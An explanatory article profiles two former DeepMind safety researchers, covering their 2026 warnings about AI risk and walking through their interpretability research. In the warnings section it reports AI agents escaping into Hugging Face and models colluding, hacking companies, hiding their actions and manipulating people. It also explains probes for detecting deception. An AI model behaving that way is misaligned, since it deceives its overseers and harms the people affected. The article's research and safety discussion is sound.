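# The research record of Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team

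## Who Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels are and what they warned of

Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels are AI safety researchers who worked on the AGI safety team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, until the summer of 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In September 2026, two days apart, they both published warnings that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and that its abilities are growing faster than anyone's understanding of how to control it.

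Most of their research concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and mechanistic interpretability, which examines a neural network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. Researchers hope interpretability will help with alignment. If they could read a model's internals reliably, they could check whether it was deceiving its users without having to trust what it writes. Both men spent years testing how well this works, and their papers are the best public evidence of what they were in a position to know when they issued their warnings.

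### Two routes to DeepMind

Chughtai studied mathematics at Trinity Hall, Cambridge, from 2017 to 2021 and left with a BA and an MMath. An early personal page, *About me*, lists a summer as a student working on PyRoss, a software library for modelling epidemics, and then a job as a scientific software engineer at the Met Office, Britain's weather service. He began working in AI in early 2022, according to *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026), an article in India's Free Press Journal that paraphrases both men's warnings at length.

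Chughtai at first worked independently and with academic groups. In July 2024 he published four research posts, on subjects ranging from what information language models have about their own situation to whether published explanations of a model's inner workings remain accurate under closer testing. He also worked at Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, where he helped write a paper on detecting deception from a model's internals. DeepMind employed him as a research engineer. His bibliographic listing on ML Anthology has nine publications.

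Engels's early research was on search algorithms that find the entries in a large collection most similar to a query. He then became a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Max Tegmark, a physicist who had moved into AI research. According to *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile from MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, he studied mechanistic interpretability in Tegmark's group and was later a research scientist at DeepMind. ML Anthology's *Tegmark, Max* lists papers that he and Tegmark published together in 2025.

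Chughtai and Engels each probably spent about a year at DeepMind, and at most two. Chughtai's deception paper and Engels's papers with Tegmark, all written before they joined, appeared at conferences in 2025. Both were established at DeepMind by June 2026, when they and their colleague Callum McDougall were the three primary contributors to a DeepMind paper.

The team they joined studies how to reduce the catastrophic risks that advanced AI may bring, according to Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026), *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The work takes several forms. Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team, describes its job in *About Me* as taking a trained network and trying to reverse engineer the algorithms it has learned. Engels's tasks were "post-training science and alignment stress testing", according to the MATS profile. Post-training is the stage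 after a model's initial training on text, when developers shape its behaviour with examples and feedback. Stress testing means trying to provoke a model into misbehaving, to find out whether its good behaviour lasts under pressure.

### The departures

Chughtai left first, in July 2026, according to his LinkedIn profile as cited in Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). He posted his warning on X and LinkedIn on 14 September. By then he had joined BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people to work on AI safety, according to Phoenix Tech's (凤凰网科技) *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report.

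Engels left in late August. He first explained his departure in an interview with NBC News, which ran on 10 September, and then in a post on X on 12 September, where he said he had left three weeks earlier. He was moving to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that Beth Barnes, a former alignment researcher at OpenAI, founded to evaluate frontier AI systems. Liu reports that METR has arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to examine their strongest internal models, including the full written reasoning those models produce before they answer. Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, joined METR at the same time. The two were to investigate incidents in which AI systems stray from human instructions or intentions, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

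Chughtai and Engels had both left DeepMind before Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly in early September, although much of the coverage presented their departures as following his. Coxon's resignation therefore cannot have been the reason they left, but it may have affected when they spoke.

Engels appears to have changed jobs because he thought another job mattered more, so "quit in protest" is also a poor description, at least of him. He wrote that he had enjoyed working at DeepMind and that his decision had surprised some friends and family. He had also turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. His complaint was about the direction of the whole industry, and Kanchwala reports no accusation from him against Google specifically. Chughtai's reasons are less well documented. In his post, he linked his alarm to what he had seen of AI development at Google, but he too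 was criticizing the technology's general course and the race between companies.

### Chughtai's warning

Reuters quotes Chughtai as writing that he was "extremely concerned by the default trajectory of this technology". He thought AI had "the potential to kill us all" and warned that little time might be left to prevent it. These statements describe what could happen, or what will happen if nobody changes course, rather than predict that AI will kill everyone.

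In Kanchwala's paraphrase, he argued that AI systems had become far more capable between early 2022, when he entered the field, and 2026, a pace of change he called staggering. He thought that knowledge of how to train an AI system to reliably want what people want was still extremely limited and was growing more slowly than the systems' abilities. If both trends continued, he argued, developers would at some point build a system much more capable than any human without knowing how to give it the right aims. As a small-scale example, he cited the reported escape of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

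Neither Reuters nor Kanchwala reports a probability or a deadline from him. In the same Reuters story, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at greater than 10 percent.

Chughtai said companies should slow their race, accept more transparency and coordinate with one another. "We need to pace AI development to a speed that society can handle", he wrote, so that people can deal with new risks before extreme harm occurs. Phoenix Tech describes him as optimistic that AI can still be developed safely, and he said that in his next job he would help more people work on reducing catastrophic risk.

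Google did not reply to a request for comment that Reuters sent outside regular business hours, and it still had not replied when Phoenix Tech published its account.

### Engels's warning

Engels's main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are repeatedly used to build more capable successors. He wrote that all the AI companies are trying to reach superintelligence and plan to do it this way. He granted that a safe version of the process could bring enormous benefits, but argued that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems safe enough to put through it. Repetition makes the process dangerous because a model with slightly wrong aims can pass them on to the next model it helps design and train, while each new generation is more capable and harder for people to check.

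As evidence, Engels cited reports from the preceding weeks of models that colluded with one another, hacked into companies, hid what they had done and manipulated people into helping them. He did not think the individual incidents were especially dangerous, but he argued that they showed present systems are not aligned well enough for recursive self-improvement. According to Liu, Engels also made a stronger claim, that AI systems seem to be getting less aligned over time. This claim was the closest to his work at DeepMind, since stress tests on successive models are one way to check it.

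Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reports his warning that AI could cause "immense harm" in the next five years. IT Home's (IT之家) *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026) reports that he called the probability frighteningly high. According to Kanchwala, he said the chance was hard to quantify, but high enough to make this the most pressing problem in the world. The two accounts of the probability are compatible, but neither gives a number.

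Liu writes that Engels has long put the chance of AI escaping human control above 20 percent. IT Home and Kanchwala both summarise his post in detail without mentioning this figure, so it may come from an interview. The figure also has no time span, and it concerns a different event from the five-year statement. AI could do immense harm while still under human control, for instance if a criminal group used it, and a loss of control might come more than five years from now. Reporting that Engels sees a 20 percent chance of catastrophe within five years would combine two claims that he seems to have made separately.

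He asked developers to keep AI progress slow enough that their ability to align models, and to measure how well aligned those models are, can keep up. In interviews summarised by International Business Times, he and Benton also called for more transparency about incidents with advanced systems. Engels told an interviewer that "There are no adults in the room", which Liu reads as a comment on an industry driven by money and competition. At METR he planned to study where misalignment arises during training, whether existing safeguards are adequate, and whether the industry is on course to solve alignment at all. Neither IT Home nor Kanchwala reports any reply to him from Google.

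Both warnings therefore rest on the technical judgment that researchers cannot yet make an AI system's aims reliable or verify them. Readers need a few ideas from interpretability to understand what the two men's papers contribute to that judgment.

### Looking inside a neural network

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind neural networks' capabilities, in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals. To do this, researchers analyse a very large quantity of numbers.

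A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, which are values set during training, then adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sums. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. For example, a single unit with weights 3 and −1 that receives the inputs 1 and 2 computes the sum 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1. A common rule keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation is 1. If the inputs are 1 and 4, the sum is −1 and the activation is 0. Only the activations change from one input to the next, because the weights stay fixed after training. A large model has thousands of activations per token at each layer, and researchers treat each token's list of activations at a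 layer as a point, or vector, in a space with thousands of dimensions.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "this text is in French". In the simplest case, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and French text pushes them in the direction (0.6, 0.8). To measure how strongly the feature is present, a researcher multiplies each activation by the matching part of the direction and adds the results. A French sentence with activations (3, 4) gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while an English sentence with activations (4, −3) gets 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. Much of interpretability research assumes that features are single directions of this kind, which is a testable hypothesis about how networks store information.

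A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns such a direction from labelled examples. It computes a score

s = w · h + b

where h is the vector of activations, w is the learned direction and b is a constant that shifts the cut-off. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a probability. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2, the French sentence scores 3, or a probability of about 0.95, and the English one scores −2, or about 0.12. A probe for deception works in the same way, except that its training examples are deceptive and honest answers. Probes are cheap to run, because the model computes the activations anyway.

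Probes can fail because they learn whatever separates their two sets of examples. If every deceptive answer in the training data is about money and every honest one is about the weather, the probe may learn to detect money. It will then score very well on similar data but miss deceptive answers about other topics. The underlying problem is distribution shift, where the data a detector is used on differ from the data it was trained on.

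A probe also requires the researcher to know in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do without that knowledge. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here the d's are the directions and the a's, which are never negative, are the amounts of each. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions. In the classic version, the penalty is the total a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ. Suppose the set contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations are again (3, 4). Three units of the first direction and four of the second rebuild the vector perfectly, with a penalty of 7. Five units of the third direction alone also rebuild it perfectly, with a penalty of only 5, so the second solution is better. A researcher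 then collects the passages on which the third direction is most active. If they are all French, the researcher labels the direction "French". The method needs no labelled examples, but it doesn't guarantee that the directions it finds are the ones the model uses, or that a person can make sense of them.

Researchers use features to describe what a network represents and circuits to explain how it gets from an input to an answer. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that together carry out one task. For example, a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One plausible circuit for this task has three stages. Some components detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name. To test a proposed circuit, researchers switch off the rest of the network, for example by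 replacing every other component's activations with their average values. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is a good candidate. The result can depend on how researchers switch off the other components, so two teams may reach different verdicts on the same circuit.

The remaining two ideas are measures of how good a detector is. Suppose a deception probe gives three deceptive answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest answers the scores 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The deceptive answer has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest answer. The AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") is this proportion, 10/12 or about 0.83. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

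Using the probe also requires choosing a threshold, the score above which it flags an answer as deceptive. With a threshold of 0.35, the probe catches all three deceptive answers but also flags one of the four honest answers, the one that scored 0.8, so its false positive rate is 25 percent. With a threshold of 0.85, the false positive rate falls to zero, but the probe catches only one of the three deceptive answers.

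For a company that monitors a widely used model, the false positive rate can matter more than the AUROC. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and a detector catches 90 percent of them with a false positive rate of 1 percent. It will correctly flag 90 conversations and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99 percent of its alarms are false. Such a detector could have an AUROC close to 1 and still overwhelm the people who check its alarms.

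## Chughtai's early papers on how networks compute their answers

Before he joined DeepMind, Chughtai worked on explaining a network's answers in terms of its internal parts. In February 2023 he and two colleagues published an account of how tiny networks learn a multiplication table. A year later he described how language models recall facts, and in July 2024 he helped test the methods researchers use to check such explanations. Other researchers have since re-examined and reworked the multiplication study, so it is now fairly clear which parts of his explanation were right.

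### A network that learns a multiplication table

Chughtai did the first project as a trainee on the MATS programme. He wrote the code and ran all the experiments, and Nanda supervised. They wanted to test the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks trained on similar tasks end up with similar features and circuits. If it holds, researchers can apply lessons from small networks to large ones; otherwise, they need automated methods that work directly on the models people use.

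In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested the hypothesis on a family of group theory tasks. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third. The rule must be associative, one member (the identity) must leave every other member unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. The numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition modulo 5, where only the remainder after division by 5 counts, so 3 + 4 = 2. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, called S₅, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters.

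The network receives two members, a and b, and has to produce their combination, ab. For S₅ the full table has 14,400 entries. The network trains on some of them and has to predict the rest. It looks up a list of numbers for each input, passes both lists through one layer of 128 neurons, and gives each of the 120 candidate answers a logit, a raw score that it then converts into a probability. The networks quickly memorised the training entries and only much later, and quite suddenly, began to get the other entries right. This pattern, called grokking, suggested that the networks had found a general method, which Chughtai set out to identify.

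### The proposed algorithm

The proposal relies on representation theory, a branch of mathematics that turns groups into matrices. A representation ρ assigns each member of the group a square grid of numbers, such that multiplying the grids mirrors combining the members:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

For addition modulo 5, one representation turns the number k into a rotation by k fifths of a full circle. The character of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its diagonal. For this rotation it is 2cos(2πk/5), which is highest when k = 0 and nothing rotates. In general, the character of the identity is at least as high as that of any other element.

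The algorithm looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and then scores each candidate answer c by the character of abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The score is at its maximum when c is the right answer, because abc⁻¹ is then the identity.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5. The number 3 becomes a rotation of 216 degrees and 4 a rotation of 288 degrees. Together they make 504 degrees, which is the same as 144. To score a candidate c, the network in effect rotates back by 72 degrees c times and checks how close it is to the starting point:

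score(c) = 2cos(2π(3 + 4 − c)/5)

The table gives the scores, along with those from a second representation that rotates twice as fast.

| Candidate c | First representation | Second representation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.62 | 0.62 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −1.62 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.62 | 0.62 | −1 |

Either representation alone gives 2 the highest score, but with the first, the nearest wrong answers score only 1.38 lower. Adding the scores from both widens the gap to 5, because only the right answer scores high under both. A network can therefore gain confidence by learning several representations and adding their scores.

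Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that networks trained on addition modulo 113 used sines and cosines in this way. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the method was a special case of one that works for any finite group. Each group has a limited number of irreducible representations, which cannot be broken down into smaller ones. S₅ has six, not counting the trivial one, which maps every member to the number 1. The simplest of the six is the sign representation, which is +1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices.

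### The evidence from weights and ablations

Chughtai examined one network trained on S₅. Its logits followed the characters of only two representations, sign and standard, which together explained 84.8 percent of the variation. When he replaced the logits with this approximation, the network's loss on unseen entries, which measures how little probability it gives to the right answers, fell by 70 percent. The unexplained part of the logits was therefore probably noise.

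The weights were also consistent with this explanation. The numbers the network looks up for its inputs could have varied in 120 independent directions but used only 17: 16 for the entries of the standard representation's matrices and 1 for the sign. Of the 128 neurons, 119 handled only the standard representation, 7 handled only the sign, and 2 were always off.

Chughtai then ran ablations, in which a researcher deletes part of a network's computation and measures the effect on its performance. The intact network had a loss of 0.0000024. Deleting the directions that encoded the standard matrix of the product ab raised the loss to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Deleting those that encoded the sign of ab raised it to only 0.0009. The neurons also carried a good deal of information about a and b separately. The algorithm doesn't use this information at that stage, and deleting it made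 no difference to the loss.

The evidence was weakest for the multiplication step. The matrix of the product explained only 11.3 percent of the variation in the standard neurons, while the separate matrices of a and b explained 76.7 percent. The neurons can only add up their inputs and replace negative sums with zero (ReLU), so it isn't obvious how they could multiply two 4 × 4 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues worked out the calculation explicitly only for one-dimensional representations such as the sign.

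### Do different networks learn the same solution?

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, using both simple networks and transformers, the architecture behind language models, with four training runs for each combination. They judged that every network used a version of the algorithm. But across 50 runs on S₅ that differed only in their random starting weights, the networks varied in which representations they learned and how many. Most often they learned two, typically sign and standard, and none learned the six-dimensional one.

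Simplicity did not explain which representations the networks learned. S₅ has two irreducible representations with 4 × 4 matrices, and the networks learned the standard one much more often than the other, although the other performs better for weights of the same overall size. Transformers learned fewer representations than the simple networks did, despite having more parameters.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a family of possible solutions, which they called weak universality, but that the particular features and circuits in any one network are somewhat arbitrary. A full explanation of one network therefore may not apply to another, even one with the same architecture and training data. If the same is true of large models, developers would have to redo at least part of the analysis after every training run. Chughtai and his colleagues still hoped that real tasks might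 have something like a periodic table of features, with each network learning its own subset.

### The rival account

Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on S₅ and the corresponding group for six objects, and reported a different algorithm in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. In their account, the network sorts rearrangements into classes and checks which class the product belongs to, and it multiplies no matrices except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

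The classes are cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the 24 rearrangements in S₅ that leave the fifth object where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed rearrangement gives a coset. The subgroup in this example has five cosets of 24 rearrangements each, one for each place the fifth object can end up.

Suppose a network has to compute whether doing two rearrangements in a row moves object 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to some place, and the second moves the contents of some place to place 5. Object 1 ends up in place 5 exactly when those two places are the same. A neuron can check this by adding two inputs. The first is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where the first rearrangement puts object 1. The second is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which place's contents the second rearrangement moves to place 5. The sum is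 zero only when the two places match. If both are place 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0, and if they are places 2 and 4, it is 2 + 2 = 4.

A single neuron of this kind is unreliable, because ReLU also turns negative sums into zero and so makes some mismatches look like matches. A second neuron with all the signs reversed fixes this, because the two outputs add up to the absolute value of the original sum, which is zero only for a match. With five objects and five places there are 25 such checks, and together they identify the product.

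Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. In more than 99 percent of the neurons, the inputs were concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup, in most cases almost perfectly. When they removed the remaining neurons from the S₅ networks, 126 of the 128 lost no accuracy. They also tested a prediction that does not follow from the matrix algorithm. If the neurons work in pairs to compute an absolute value, then replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve the network, even without retraining. Accuracy stayed perfect, and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

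Two teams could examine the same networks and disagree about the algorithm because counting matching cosets can produce the same pattern of logits as multiplying matrices and taking the character. For the standard representation, the character of abc⁻¹ equals the number of objects that ab and c put in the same place, minus 1. The right answer agrees with ab on all five objects and scores 4, while an answer that agrees on two scores 1. The match between logits and characters had seemed to be strong evidence for the matrix algorithm, but it could not show which of the two algorithms a network used.

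Stander and colleagues judged that most of the original evidence fitted their own account equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest. Apart from the sign, they found no lookup table of matrices and no matrix multiplication. They concluded that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly. The dispute was friendly. Chughtai discussed the work with them while it was under way, and their acknowledgements thank Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

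### How later work reconciled the two

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons but neither had described the whole mechanism. In the standard representation of S₅, there are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each object, and the matrix for a rearrangement moves these vectors among themselves just as the rearrangement moves the objects. Each neuron's input weights come from applying the matrix to one of the five vectors and measuring the result along a fixed direction. The weights are therefore combinations of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. They also take only five values, one for each vector, which makes them constant on cosets, the property Stander and colleagues had observed.

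This also explained a puzzling result from the 50 runs. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the other four-dimensional representation. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the first representation needs 25 neurons and the second needs 100. Networks favoured the representations of S₅ in an order that follows the size of these sets rather than the size of the matrices.

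Wu and colleagues also introduced a stricter test. They reasoned that a correct explanation should allow a short proof that the network is accurate, without trying every input. They turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy, and ran these programs on 100 networks trained on S₅. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long as checking every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, many of which turned out not to work as the explanation describes. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any network. They could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix algorithm either, because it doesn't explain what the ReLU neurons do.

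Wu and colleagues acknowledged that a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, since a partly correct explanation may still give no guarantee. But they also repeated the coset study's interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and the results came out in the same direction. Passing these intervention tests was therefore weaker evidence for the coset explanation than it had appeared.

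Networks also learn addition modulo a prime number, even though this group has no smaller subgroups to provide useful cosets. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed that networks use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers reached close together by counting round the circle of numbers in steps of a suitable size. Each neuron is active on one such set, and the network finds the answer where the sets overlap. They found this pattern in simple networks and in transformers with one to four layers, including networks that earlier researchers had thought used different algorithms.

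McCracken and colleagues say that the coset study refuted Chughtai's claim of universality. That seems too strong, because Wu and colleagues found neurons built from single representations in every network they examined. The work on approximate cosets itself supports something close to weak universality, in which different networks carry out the same abstract algorithm in different ways.

In *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues proved that two-layer networks with very small starting weights learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs are encoded. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues proved that training almost always drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, paired with its mirror image where the two differ. For groups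 in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter, they also showed that each neuron ends up with the representation that was strongest in it at the start. This is consistent with a 2023 suggestion by Chughtai and colleagues that the starting weights might hold clues to what a network would learn.

The proof by He and colleagues covers idealised networks that square their inputs instead of using ReLU and that train on the whole table. In their experiments, larger representations took up more neurons, but the largest one never appeared in Chughtai's 50 runs on S₅, so which representations a network learns still depends on details that nobody has fully worked out. Chughtai was right that networks build this computation from representations and that which ones they use varies between runs, but his account of how the neurons multiply has not held up.

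### How a language model recalls that the Colosseum is in Italy

Chughtai next turned to real language models. In *Summing Up The Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda studied how a model completes a sentence such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten kinds of fact, including sports, capital cities and employers. They found similar mechanisms in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model.

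Each layer of such a model has attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each token separately. All these components add their outputs to a running total, and the model computes the logits from that total in a final step that is close to a weighted sum. Researchers can therefore split the logit for "Italy" into contributions from individual components. Chughtai and colleagues extended this method by also splitting each head's contribution by the tokens it drew information from.

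Earlier research had suggested that the model looks up the Colosseum and extracts the one fact that the sentence requires. Chughtai and colleagues found a less tidy process, in which four mechanisms each add support for "Italy":

- **Subject heads** draw on "Colosseum" and support things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome. They do this even when the fact is irrelevant. For a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, a subject head still adds support for "basketball".
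- **Relation heads** draw on "country" and support many countries, with no preference for the right one.
- **Mixed heads** draw on both parts of the sentence.
- **MLPs** support many countries, much as relation heads do.

The model answers "Italy" because all the contributions support it. It ranks Italy first among possible next words, Albania second and Rome third. Albania is a country but has no connection with the Colosseum, while Rome is closely connected with it but isn't a country. The same addition happens within a single mixed head, which adds about 1.26 to the logit for "Italy", with 0.96 coming from the tokens for the Colosseum and 0.30 from "is in the country of".

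Chughtai and colleagues compared this with a network that has to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the answers, or it could add 1 point if the number is divisible by 2 and 1 point if it is divisible by 3, then subtract 1.5. The total is positive only if the number passes both tests, so 12 scores 0.5 and 8 scores −0.5. The researchers speculated that models tend to use this approach because several simple circuits in parallel are easier to learn than one long chain of steps. The networks that learned multiplication tables had also added up scores from separate representations.

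All four mechanisms contributed to the right answer's logit. Across the whole dataset, subject heads contributed 18 percent, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLPs 30 percent, not counting some components that lowered the logit. In the ablation tests, Chughtai and colleagues removed only each component's direct effect on the logits, because other components tend to compensate when one is deleted completely. On the prompts about which country a place is in, removing the subject heads raised the loss by 250 percent, the relation heads by 710 percent, the mixed heads by 375 percent and the MLPs by 207 percent. The effects varied widely between kinds of fact. Removing the relation heads raised the loss by only 11 percent on questions about nutrients, and removing the subject heads raised it by only 17 percent on questions about sports.

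They also offered a partial explanation of the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". The circuits they found extract B from A but not the reverse, so training on "A is B" would not strengthen recall of A from B. They called this evidence indirect and suggestive.

The study used a small dataset, and its line between mixed heads and the other types was partly arbitrary. A head counted as a subject or relation head if one source contributed more than ten times as much as the other. Chughtai and colleagues did not claim to have found every mechanism. In the larger Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, some relation heads did favour the right answer, apparently because other heads had already copied information about the subject into the relation tokens. When the researchers blocked that copying, the effect disappeared in the head they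 examined. They expected larger models to have more sophisticated circuits, so it is risky to apply an explanation of a small model to a larger one.

### Testing the tests

Researchers who look for one circuit can easily miss this kind of parallel support. The best-known circuit in a language model supplies "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John at the shop. Its discoverers explained how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, chooses between the two names, but they didn't study how it works out that the next word should be a name. Which of these tasks a circuit must perform depends on how researchers test it.

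Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how researchers test whether a circuit is "faithful", meaning that it reproduces the full model's behaviour. Researchers do this by ablating everything outside the circuit. They can ablate whole components or only the connections between them, and can replace the ablated activations with zeros, random noise, average activations or activations from another sentence. Miller and colleagues identified six such choices, and no two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all six the same way.

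For the circuit that picks the name, the score compares the lead of the right name over the wrong one in the circuit and in the full model:

score = 100 × (lead in the circuit) / (lead in the full model)

If "Mary" leads "John" by 4 in the full model and by 3 with only the circuit active, the score is 75 percent. A score above 100 percent means the right name has a larger lead in the circuit than in the full model, and a score below zero means the circuit puts the wrong name ahead. The original researchers reported 87 percent, which suggests that the circuit captures most of the behaviour. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in a different way.

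| Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate whole components | Ablate individual connections | Substantially higher |
| Fill in average activations | Fill in activations from another sentence | Lower |
| Ablate only at token positions outside the circuit | Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average the leads, then take the percentage | Take each sentence's percentage, then average | Substantially higher |

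The same circuit scored above 100 percent or below zero, depending on the combination. The version that best matched the original claim ablated connections and distinguished between token positions, and its median score was well over 100 percent. If the discoverers had used it, they would have been less confident in their circuit and might have chosen a different one.

The score even depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the model's. Suppose the circuit has a lead of 2 on each of two sentences, while the full model has a lead of 4 on the first and 1 on the second. Averaging the leads first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.5 for the model, a score of 80 percent. Scoring each sentence separately gives 50 and 200 percent, which average to 125 percent. The real scores varied far more, reaching tens of thousands of percent on a few sentences. A circuit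 can therefore match the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

Miller and colleagues tested whether there is a true circuit that a better method could reveal. They used tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from written programs, so they knew exactly what each network did. One program reports, at each position in a string of letters, what share of the letters so far are x. For the string y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. One connection in this network carries only information about position, which the program needs to calculate the share.

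Filling that connection with zeros destroys the information and breaks the network, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. It seems not to belong when it is filled with activations from another string, because the third position is still the third position and nothing changes. Both results are correct because the two tests measure different things. Three automated search methods that relied on substituted activations had appeared to fall short when earlier researchers judged them against the zero-based circuit. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit defined by substituted activations and applied all three to connections, each method found the circuit perfectly.

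The choice made a large difference on a recall task much like those in Chughtai's earlier study, where a model names the sport of a famous player. With three possible sports, guessing gives 33 percent, and the model scored roughly that when the researchers replaced everything with average activations. When they instead used activations from a sentence about a player of a different sport, the proposed circuit scored zero, because those activations carried information about the wrong sport. This did not disprove the original finding, since the researchers behind it had wanted to locate where recall happens and had not claimed to have the full circuit.

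Miller and colleagues recommended that researchers state exactly which task they expect a circuit to perform, match the ablation to it, and report the worst cases as well as the average. They also released software that makes it faster to compare methods. Even careful researchers face the problem they described, because some of the choices have no single correct option. Wu and colleagues cited their study in October 2024 as evidence that many common interpretations are imprecise or incomplete, and offered proofs of accuracy as a more robust test. So far they have shown that such proofs work for about half of their networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than language models.

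## Engels's discovery of circular features in language models

While Chughtai studied circuits, Engels studied the features that circuits work on. As a doctoral student at MIT, he and four co-authors, including Tegmark, questioned an assumption behind most interpretability methods, that each feature is a single direction in the space of activations. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), they found that some language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which take up two dimensions. Other researchers have since found the same circles, but they also found that at least one model doesn't add days or months by moving around them, and that the gaps between the days on the circle seem to be mostly empty.

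### The one-dimensional assumption

The assumption comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which combined two claims. The first is that every feature lies along a line, so a single number describes it. The second is that a model's activations are the sum of a few features at a time. Engels and colleagues kept the second claim and tested the first.

A model can represent "this text is in French" with one number, because the statement is just more or less true. One number is less obviously enough for the day of the week. A model could give each day its own unrelated direction, but its activations would then not reflect that Tuesday follows Monday, or that Monday comes again after Sunday. Arranging the days in a circle captures both facts. If models store concepts in this way, a method that looks for single directions may split one concept into several parts.

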